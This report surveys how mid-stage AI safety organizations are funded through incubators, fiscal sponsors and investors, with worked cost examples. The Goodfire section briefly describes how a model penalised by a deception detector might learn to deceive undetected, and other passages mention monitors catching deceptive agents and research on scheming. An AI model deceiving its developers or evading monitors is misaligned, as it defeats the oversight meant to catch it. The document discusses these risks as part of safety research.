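Coordinal is the best documented of the eleven because its co-founder, Ronak Mehta, wrote a frank postmortem. Mehta split from a first co-founder in January 2025 and joined Jacques Thibodeau, who had been building something similar in the same programme. A funder had heard both their pitches and declined. Coordinal's funding proposal confirms that they had raised nothing when they began looking for grants. They prepared applications to Open Philanthropy, SFF, ARIA and the Foresight Institute, but won no grants from any of them.

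That April, someone from a shared office put Mehta back in touch with the funder who had declined. Coordinal got a $125,000 investment after an email that took three hours to write. Mehta says more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and the rest covers two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Coordinal next asked for $1 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which turned it down in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

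Mehta concluded that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps founders trying without letting them succeed. Coordinal's trouble also had other causes. Mehta built tools that AI companies soon built themselves, showed the work to almost nobody, and spent too long on a platform instead of on test results that funders could have judged. Matching co-founders is central to most incubators, but three of Mehta's partnerships ended between January 2025 and January 2026.

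In early 2026, Luthien instead joined a second incubator, Seldon Lab, which accepts only companies. Luthien explained that grants came too slowly for the market it was trying to influence, and that it was still waiting for the IRS to rule on whether its donors could deduct their gifts. TamperSec, a company from the start, offered new staff stock options. Groups that become companies stop competing for grants, which helps the groups still seeking them.

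### Halcyon and the other incubators

Halcyon Futures backs people who have already had successful careers. It gives founders seed money, introduces them to co-founders, helps with operations and sometimes takes a board seat, according to Granted AI. In Founder Lodge's profile *Halcyon Futures*, founder Mike McCormick claims that Halcyon helped start more than 20 organizations and companies in two years, which went on to raise over $300 million.

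That averages up to $15 million each, but a few companies could account for most of it. Halcyon helped launch Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally and has raised $150 million in a single round. It is unclear whether McCormick's total includes that round. The founders Halcyon backs might also have raised money without it. Halcyon offers a new nonprofit up to $3 million, enough to cover Marram, the hypothetical group with eight staff, for three years. An incubator with that much money can fund its own projects through the mid-stage range, unlike Catalyze's seed network.

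Neither Halcyon's claim nor Catalyze's comes with a closure rate like the one Ambitious Impact gives for its charities.

*Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists several other incubators, but many of them build companies, so a founder whose idea has no customers has fewer to choose from. Mehta attended one of the company-building incubators, 5050, and found that most of the safety work investors would pay for was security software.

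These programmes would do little for Marram, which already has founders, a team and results. The Mozilla Foundation has designed a later-stage incubator for technology projects that have built a prototype but cannot yet support themselves. An AI safety version might take groups of Marram's size and prepare them for their first large grant.

### Whether incubators widen the gap

Starting more organizations could make the mid-stage gap worse if later funders can't support the ones that already exist. A reader raised a related worry in a comment on *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, Catalyze Impact's first call for founders. The reader agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but pointed out that starting many doesn't by itself produce a great world.

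Suppose 20 mid-stage groups look for growth money each year and ten get it. An incubator then adds ten more groups. What happens next depends on why funders weren't already supporting more:

| Situation | Groups seeking money | Funded | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incubator | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Incubator, but funders have time for only ten grants | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Incubator, funders support all good groups, and half of the new ones are good | 30 | 15 | 15 |
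| The same, but 80% of the new ones are good | 30 | 18 | 12 |

An incubator increases the number of failures in every case here, and would do so unless all ten of its groups found money. More failures don't necessarily mean less good gets done. In the last row, funders support eight extra groups, while two extra groups close. Even in the second row, the incubator could help if its groups were better than those they replaced.

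Evidence supports both views of the funders. Coefficient's main complaint has been too little staff time, which fits the second row. Manifund expects a lot of new money in 2026 and sees too few good opportunities to spend it on, which fits the last two rows. Manifund was raising money to seed new projects when it wrote that.

Incubated groups still take time to evaluate, even if their clearer plans and tested teams make them easier to fund, which is the usual reply to the objection. Suppose funders have 800 hours and 20 ordinary applicants that take 40 hours each, so they can evaluate them all. If an incubator adds ten groups that take only 30 hours each and are evaluated first, those groups use 300 hours. The remaining 500 hours are enough for only 12 of the original 20 applicants, and the other eight aren't evaluated. Something like this may already happen among charities, since Savoie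 thought that some funders preferred Ambitious Impact's charities to identical ones from elsewhere.

Incubators can reduce the problem by asking later funders, before choosing founders, what they would support. Coefficient objected to Mehta's research experience, and Catalyze could have discussed this with Coefficient before the programme began. Working with fewer founders at a time should also help. Catalyze now gives one-to-one support instead of running a large class.

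The objection seems right when grantmakers are overwhelmed, as they were in 2025, and weaker when they have more money than good proposals. An incubator can't know which situation it will face, because its groups will need larger grants a year or two after it picks them.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

Many donors can give only to registered charities, and a new group may not be one. Most donor-advised funds have this restriction, as Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* notes, and so do many private foundations. In the US, a group that expects to take in $50,000 or less can apply for charitable status on a short form and usually hears back within months, according to a commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization*. Mid-stage organizations are too big for the short form, but a fiscal sponsor can share its own charitable status with them.

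In Model A sponsorship, the fullest kind, the project has no legal existence of its own. It becomes part of the sponsor, and its leader becomes the sponsor's employee, according to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, including Apart Research. The rest of the team also work for the sponsor, as employees or contractors, and the sponsor applies for any visas they need.

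Suppose a foundation wants to give Marram $300,000 and Marram's sponsor charges 7%. The foundation signs the grant agreement with the sponsor, which receives all the money. The sponsor keeps $21,000 and records the other $279,000 as Marram's. Marram's director decides how to spend it, and the sponsor pays the salaries and bills after checking that each one serves a charitable purpose. SFF's 2025 award to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, worked this way. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for the $200,000 award, of which $110,000 was a matching pledge.

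The sponsor's accounts list the $279,000 as Marram's, but Marram does not own it. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* requires a sponsor's agreement with a project to give the sponsor complete control over the money, with no legal duty to spend it on the project. A sponsor that ignored its projects' wishes would soon lose them, but a project director who falls out with the sponsor is in a weak position. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsors, states in its *Governance* that it answers to Rethink Priorities' board.

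The sponsor is also responsible if something goes wrong, and a lawsuit against one project could damage all the others, so sponsors tend to be cautious about hiring, travel and spending. As charities, they can do only limited lobbying and can't support political candidates, so they would be a poor fit for a group like the Center for AI Policy, which existed to lobby.

Fiscal sponsorship helps with the public support test, which a charity with one dominant private funder can fail. The test applies to the sponsor's combined income across all its projects, so a project doesn't have to pass it alone. This protection would be weaker if all the sponsor's projects relied on the same private foundation, because the rules would count that foundation as one donor.

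A project that leaves its sponsor needs a new legal home, and the sponsor has to agree to transfer the money, contracts and staff. Intellectual property can complicate the move because, according to Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), the sponsor owns whatever the project creates unless their agreement provides otherwise. Apollo Research (2026) left its sponsor in January to become a company. According to Luthien, Apollo hired outside valuers and paid the nonprofit the market price for its intellectual property.

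Sponsored projects can leave their host more easily early on. *What we learned spinning out a project* describes how Hive, a small charity, first planned to keep its project Sentient Futures inside the organization. Experienced operations staff warned Hive that long sponsorships become a burden and make it unclear who is in charge, and that separation gets harder every year.

### Sponsors that pass money to a separate body

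In another arrangement, called Model C, the project is its own legal entity and the sponsor makes grants to it. Marram would employ its own staff, own its work, carry its own risks and file its own tax returns. The sponsor would take in donations, check that Marram's plans were charitable and pass the money on. Model C suits a foreign charity or an organization that is waiting for the IRS to recognize its tax-exempt status. It would give Marram more freedom but save it much less work.

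Model C should therefore cost less. The Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost*, for example, lists 8% for Model A and 6.5% for Model C within the US.

### What the sponsors charge

AI safety projects can choose between specialist and general sponsors. Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor, hosts about 600 projects, from festivals to disaster relief. The research group Convergence Analysis also hosts a few outside teams, on terms set out in its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The charity Anti Entropy runs SparkWell as a temporary sponsor, and promises in *Announcing SparkWell* to turn projects into independent organizations within 6 to 24 months. The details for Rethink Priorities come from its *Special Projects*, and the minimum for Players Philanthropy Fund comes from Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*.

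| Sponsor | Fee | What it does | Whom it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5%–10% of income | Accounting, tax, legal compliance, payroll and staff matters | AI safety projects, especially small or temporary ones |
| Rethink Priorities | Usually from 14% | The same, plus recruitment, visas, events and training for managers | New and growing projects it considers promising |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits, with possible extra charges | Bookkeeping, bill payment, tax receipts, annual audit | Almost any charitable project with at least $30,000 a year |
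| Manifund | Up to 5% of donations | Grant agreements and payments | Projects that its donors and regrantors fund |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | Payroll, bookkeeping, tax and regulatory filings | Safety research spending at least $100,000 a year |
| SparkWell | 7% of income | Bookkeeping, compliance, mentoring and help with independence | Early projects that plan to leave |

Unlike the other organizations in this section, Manifund mainly moves money and doesn't run projects' daily affairs. It explains in *Ways to give* that it takes a 5% cut, instead of raising money for its own costs, to find out whether donors think the service is worth that much.

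Rethink Priorities offers the most but is hard to get into. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, although some of the others may have chosen to go elsewhere. It does serve organizations of mid-stage size. Its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* reports that the seven projects it supported in 2024 expected to spend a total of $6.45 million. That is an average of about $920,000, close to the $960,000 that Marram spends.

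At 14%, Marram would pay Rethink Priorities $134,400 a year, compared with $48,000 at Ashgro's lowest rate. The $86,400 difference equals what Apart budgeted per staff member in 2025, so it would be worth paying only if the extra help replaced about one full-time job. That might happen in a year with several hires and visa applications. Rethink Priorities' recruiters had run 16 hiring rounds for sponsored projects by the end of 2025.

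A 14% fee can also exceed a funder's limit on overhead. If a restricted grant of $300,000 allows 10% for overhead, or $30,000, the sponsor's fee alone is $42,000. Marram would have to cover the other $12,000 from general support or persuade the funder that some of the sponsor's work was a direct cost of the project.

These fees don't cover fundraising. Players Philanthropy Fund researches possible grants but doesn't raise money for its projects. Rethink Priorities will review a funding application but won't write it or speak to funders. Convergence wants projects to have strong funding prospects before they apply.

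### The cost of independence

A sponsor's fee is a percentage of a project's budget, so it grows in proportion to the budget, but much of the work doesn't. An organization with $2 million files the same kind of tax return as one with $300,000. As an invented example, suppose an independent organization spends $25,000 a year on tax filings, insurance and legal advice, plus 5% of its budget on finance and payroll. On a $2 million budget, the 5% is $100,000, slightly more than Apart's average cost for one person. On a $300,000 budget, it is $15,000, which would pay for about two months of that person's time.

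| Yearly budget | Independent | Sponsor at 5% | At 7% | At 10% | At 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| $2 million | $125,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |

On a budget of $300,000, every sponsor except the most expensive costs less than independence. With these figures, a 10% sponsor costs more than independence above $500,000 and a 7% sponsor above $1.25 million, while a 5% sponsor is cheaper at any size. A large project therefore has good reason to ask for a lower rate. Rethink Charity, a former sponsor, charged 7% on the first $200,000, 3.5% on the next $800,000 and 2% on anything above $1 million, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity*. That comes to $62,000 on a budget of $2 million, about half the cost of independence under the same figures.

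The comparison makes sponsors look slightly better than they are, because a sponsored organization still needs someone to plan budgets, approve expenses and deal with the sponsor. Apart Research set aside $47,600, or 5% of its $954,800 budget, for Ashgro's accounting, legal support and charitable status. It budgeted another $60,000 for software, rent and other indirect costs, and its salary budget covered some operations work. With the invented costs, independence would have cost Apart about $73,000, so Ashgro would have saved it roughly $25,000, or ten days of spending.

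Marram's figures are almost the same. Even a sponsor that did all of this work for free would save it only $73,000, less than a month's spending, and Marram would still have to raise nearly $890,000. Cheap administration is worth having, and it frees the director to raise money, but it can't close a funding gap as large as the ones mid-stage organizations describe.

The people who run these organizations often value the time sponsors save them more than the money. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said Rethink Priorities saved his team hundreds of hours during its hiring rounds. Rethink Priorities sponsored both Epoch and Apollo before they became independent. Sponsorship may not be what made them successful, since Rethink Priorities chose them from a long queue and Apollo already had large funders when it arrived.

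### Sharing specialists and offices

An independent organization can still share administrators with other organizations. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* describes a hypothetical group that needs 2,000 hours of administrative work a year, about one full-time job, split equally between legal compliance, finance, staff matters and recruitment. The group could hire one person for all of it or buy 500 hours from each of four specialists. The guide recommends the specialists because few people are good at all four jobs, and it estimates that they might need 5% to 15% fewer hours. It describes this estimate as speculative, and its author works for a team that sells such services.

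Jitasa, a bookkeeping company, has more than 300 employees and serves over 1,500 small nonprofits, about five per employee. Few eight-person charities could otherwise afford a fifth of an accountant's time with a whole department's support. Impact Ops, an agency closer to AI safety, does finance, recruitment and legal setup for organizations that have or want their own legal entity. It also keeps SparkWell's books, so a problem at Impact Ops could affect SparkWell projects that have never dealt with it.

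Shared offices can't save much on rent either. Apart, for example, spent $60,000, or 6% of its budget, on rent, software and similar costs. The people in a shared office may matter more. Catalyze held its London programme with help from the staff of LISA, a shared office for AI safety groups, and Coordinal got its only investment through a contact at a shared office. That contact would have been little use if the funder hadn't already heard Mehta's pitch and seen that the project had progressed. Still, for founders without connections, a desk near people who know funders may be worth more than the rent it saves, though most such desks are in a few expensive cities.

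### When a sponsor closes

In February 2024 the Open Collective Foundation, an American fiscal sponsor, told its more than 600 projects that it was dissolving. It had grown quickly during the pandemic without building the systems to handle that growth, and its fees didn't cover the cost of its services and software platform. It had stopped taking new projects a few months earlier while it looked for a solution.

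In its email, the Open Collective Foundation gave projects until March 15 to accept donations, June 30 to stop employing anyone, and September 30 to spend their money or move it to another charity. That left them at most six weeks to find another way to receive new grants. If Marram had been one of these projects and was expecting a decision on a large grant in April, it would have needed a new sponsor before the funder could pay.

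*An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that many projects had found new sponsors or become charities themselves, and that many others had to stop. By then the foundation had frozen all the remaining accounts. The closures had nothing to do with the projects' performance or their donors' opinion of them.

Closures can go more smoothly. Rethink Charity, which had 13 projects, decided to end its sponsorship programme in 2022 because other organizations could do the job as well for a similar price. AI safety groups probably have more choice of sponsor now, including several specialists, but many of these are small, and some of the larger general sponsors set minimums. Proteus Fund, for instance, excludes projects with less than $500,000 a year (*Fiscal Sponsorship FAQ*, 2025).

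A sponsor can also cause this kind of trouble by ending its agreement with a project. Players Philanthropy Fund and its projects can each do so with 60 days' notice. A project may like being able to leave that quickly, but 60 days is half of the four months Marram might wait for one funder's decision. Before signing, its director should ask how long the sponsor must keep paying staff after giving notice, who would own the research, and whether the sponsor's fees cover its costs, since the sponsor with the lowest fee may be losing money.

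## Raising investment instead of grants

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so a safety group that wants investors' money has to become a company or set one up. Slow grants were one reason Luthien did so in early 2026. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, a post by a career adviser, recommends trying for grants first and forming a company if the few large funders refuse. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* instead advises founders to first ask who benefits from their work and whether any of them can pay.

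### What safety groups can sell

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn, lists five kinds of safety work that customers might buy: tools for evaluating models, monitoring of AI agents, interpretability (working out how a model functions internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and computer security. A product that meets an ordinary commercial need can sometimes also serve a larger safety purpose. For example, a firm may buy a monitor to stop an AI agent from leaking company secrets, and a good enough monitor might also catch a more capable agent deceiving its developers.

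Investors already back such products. White Circle, which checks how AI models behave after companies deploy them, raised $11 million, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises 11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026).

Theoretical research is harder to sell because anyone can read a published paper for free. Congress doesn't pay the groups that lobby it, and a watchdog that takes money from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them. It is less clear whether training programmes could earn revenue. Manifund thinks they could charge students or the organizations that hire their graduates, but most AI safety courses are free, and MATS pays its fellows.

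This limits how much investment can help with a mid-stage gap. Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, which both closed, offered nothing that customers would obviously buy. Most groups with something to sell are technical, and Apart's leaders thought technical groups already got grants more easily. Marram, the hypothetical group with eight staff, could sell its tests for hidden abilities to AI companies, though some might prefer to buy tests that their models would pass.

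### What $100,000 buys

Many startups raise their first money through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), which the startup investor Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, the two sides usually negotiate only a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money can convert into shares. Goez notes in *Evaluating a Post-Money SAFE for Your B2B AI Startup* that a SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date.

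The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* (SAIF) offers safety startups $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. Granted AI lists the cap as "post-money", which means that the $10 million includes money raised through SAFEs. The investor's share is therefore:

$100,000 / $10,000,000 = 1%

This share shrinks when the company issues shares to new investors. In the invented examples below, they buy a fifth of the company each time:

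| Company's value before the new money | New money | SAIF's share before the round | SAIF's share after it | Value of SAIF's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.25 million | 2% | 1.6% | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | 1% | 0.8% | $100,000 |
| $40 million | $10 million | 1% | 0.8% | $400,000 |

In the first row, the company is worth less than the cap, so SAIF gets its shares at the same price as the new investors. In the last row, the cap lets SAIF buy at a quarter of the new investors' price, which is its reward for investing early. If the company shuts down before selling any shares, SAIF will probably lose most or all of its money.

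SAIF's $100,000 would keep Marram running for less than six weeks. McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* describes the fund as a step towards a startup programme or a seed round. Marram would have to sell 9.6% of itself to raise its yearly budget of $960,000 at SAIF's cap. In Y Combinator's own example, the terms are less generous, and a company gives up 15% for $1 million. If Marram sold 15% every year, its original owners would have 52% left after four years (0.85⁴). Investment can replace grants for a while, but eventually customers have to cover the costs.

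### Investors who say they weigh safety

Several investors look for companies that make AI safer. Juniper Ventures backs only "AI assurance" companies, which make tools that help keep AI secure and reliable. Macroscopic, the Swiss foundation, makes investments as well as grants, and Halcyon has a venture capital arm alongside its nonprofit.

| Investor | What is known about its size | Some of its investments |
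|---|---|---|
| SAIF | $100,000 per company at first, over 25 companies | Apollo, Lucid Computing, AI Underwriting Company |
| Juniper Ventures | Fund size unpublished | Apollo, Goodfire, Workshop Labs |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined | Apollo, Anthropic |
| Halcyon Ventures | Joined a €3.6 million round in January 2026 | Asymmetric Security |

Few of these investors say how much they put into each company. DNV, which sets standards for safety-critical industries, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, but that doesn't show how much Juniper invests in each company. Tech.eu's *Investor profile* gives the total for Asymmetric Security's round but not Halcyon's share. The $100 million figure for Macroscopic in Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures* equals the amount Manifund expected Macroscopic to give in 2026, so some of that money may go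 to companies, leaving less for nonprofits.

These investors are also not fully independent of one another. SAIF, Juniper and Macroscopic all invested in Apollo's seed round, and *Founder Toolkit* names SAIF's founder, Geoff Ralston, as a backer of Juniper. It also lists Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment fund, whose profits go to AI safety nonprofits. Founders turned down by these investors can still try ordinary venture capital firms, but they need a convincing business plan.

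### Goodfire and Apollo

Goodfire sells a platform for examining AI models and changing how they behave. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists a $7 million seed round in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* confirms the 2026 round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and Juniper took part.

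Goodfire's seed round alone would have paid for seven years of Marram, so the company skipped the mid-stage range. Few seed grantees could do the same. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, describes previously building a recruiting company that raised about $80 million.

Apollo Research started under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a company because demand for its research and testing was growing, and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It created a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. The venture firm 50Y led the company's seed round. Apollo didn't publish the amount, but investors offered more than it wanted to take.

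Apollo had warned foundations since 2023 that it might do this, and it still expects philanthropy to pay for some of its research and its policy work. It already had large funders and gave growth as its reason, so it isn't an example of investment getting a group through the mid-stage gap. Luthien is a closer example, but it converted too recently to tell whether the change helped.

### Whether investors have the missing money

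The main argument for forming a company is that investors have far more money than donors and are less concentrated. In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes put venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They note that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the biggest AI safety funders give away in a year. Both writers have helped run a programme for safety startups, and Mawby is building a safety startup.

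Very little of the $190 billion went to safety. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that 25 AI safety companies raised $626 million in 2025, slightly more than the roughly $570 million that the main philanthropic funders gave that year. Companies raised another $439 million in the first five months of 2026. At that pace they would raise about $1.05 billion that year, well below the $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders were expected to give.

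New Market Pitch sells market reports and defines safety broadly, so its figures are weak evidence. A third of the 2026 money went to LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Of the nine companies on the 2026 list, Goodfire is the only one that Hobbhahn or Manifund mentions as a safety company. The count also leaves out rounds of undisclosed size, such as Apollo's. Still, investors don't seem to have a vast amount of money ready for safety work.

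Investors offer an alternative to grantmakers, who are scarce. Manifund expects funding for AI safety to grow much faster than the number of people who can judge grants. A company with paying customers can grow without a grantmaker's approval. It also learns from its sales within days whether customers want its product, whereas a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds.

A company can't receive tax-deductible donations. At a 37% tax rate, a donor can give a charity $100 of income or invest the $63 left after tax, so the charity gets 59% more. Manifund thinks an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would easily outweigh this. That chance would make a company's expected size 90% larger, which does outweigh the 59%, but by less than Manifund suggests, and the 10% is only an illustration.

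### Whether customers pull the work off course

Customers usually want AI that works well for them now, which may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* accepts that nonprofits also bend their plans to please funders, but argues that those funders are at least trying to improve the world. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* who was considering building safety monitors worried that the monitors might in practice just make AI more reliable for business use.

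Some supporters of safety companies concede part of this. Hobbhahn admits that short-term profit can pull a company "sideways" from the main problem. Ralston writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that markets alone are unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, including misaligned AI. One of SAIF's companies protects small businesses from cyberattacks, which is useful but a poor fit for a grant meant to prevent human extinction.

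OpenAI's history, the usual warning against raising investment, is a poor guide to what will happen to Apollo. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*. But OpenAI needed huge sums to build ever more powerful models. A company that sells tests for those models needs much less money and faces different temptations.

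Goodfire is a more relevant test. The company now uses interpretability to train models as well as to inspect finished ones, and says that training this way halved one model's rate of false statements. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises critics' concern that the practice could ruin the tools. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, and developers could then mistake it for an honest model.

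Goodfire says it is managing this risk. Its method breaks each change that training would make into parts and applies only selected ones. One commenter thought this might avoid the problem, but another replied that it would work only if researchers understood every part. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that investors had pushed Goodfire in this direction, and its founders may simply believe in it. But customers have an obvious reason to want fewer false statements, and less reason to care whether the detector still works on a much more capable model.

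Apollo's record since January gives little sign of drift. In May it was hiring for research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. In September it argued that outside evaluators need the same access to AI companies as employees. Stronger outside testing would probably be good for safety, and it would also be good for Apollo's business. Eight months is too short a time to tell what Apollo will do when safety and its business conflict.

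OpenAI's change has also made fundraising harder for groups that remain nonprofits. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory with a mid-stage budget of under $3 million, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025) that foundations ask how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI". Some organizations stay in the mid-stage range by choice. Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status, because she wanted some AI experts to have no financial stake in the technology.

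### What public-benefit status requires

Goodfire, Apollo and Luthien are public benefit corporations (PBCs), companies that name a public benefit in their founding documents. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of a PBC to balance that benefit against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director meets this duty by making an informed decision, free of personal conflicts, that at least some sensible person would approve.

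The law gives directors more freedom to put safety before profit, but does little to make them do so. They owe no duty to the public the company promises to help. They must report on progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless the company chooses to publish more. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance safety and profit, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company, with a lower threshold for large listed companies. SAIF's 1% would be too small, and SAIF owns no shares until its SAFE converts. At Goodfire's valuation, a 2% stake is worth $25 million, so the people able to sue are mostly the investors whose influence critics fear.

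Companies can add stronger protection. Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors", who may put the mission above other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director, holds one of the three current seats. Mission directors would hold two seats if the board grew to six, so the other directors can outvote them in either case. Luthien gave its founders' shares seven votes each. If other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. Their majority protects the mission from investors, but not from founders who change their minds. Luthien's charter also allows for an independent mission director, but the company has set no date for appointing one.

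### Between seed and later rounds

A safety company can also get stuck after its first round, but the available figures don't show how often this happens. New Market Pitch classes 17 of the 25 rounds in 2025 as companies' first. In the first five months of 2026, only three of nine were first rounds, and those three received 9% of the money. The nine rounds ranged from $2 million to $150 million. None was between $7 million and $30 million, though the list omits White Circle's $11 million round, which would fall in that gap. Two companies also raised modest later rounds, of $3.2 million and $7 million.

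The count, like a list of grants, leaves out everyone who sought money and didn't get it. A better test would follow the 17 first-time companies from 2025 and record how many sought a second round and how many got one. Some would probably run short of money because of their own mistakes. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* criticizes founders in the field for raising too little, too late, and then spending time on fundraising that they could have spent on research.

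If companies do face a gap, it is probably at a larger size than the one nonprofits describe. The median round in 2025 was $9 million, enough to run Marram for more than nine years at its current size. But investors would expect Marram to grow quickly and to show sales before they funded another round, and many technology firms struggle at that point. Without those sales, Marram would have a larger payroll than before and fewer potential donors, because many donors can give only to charities.
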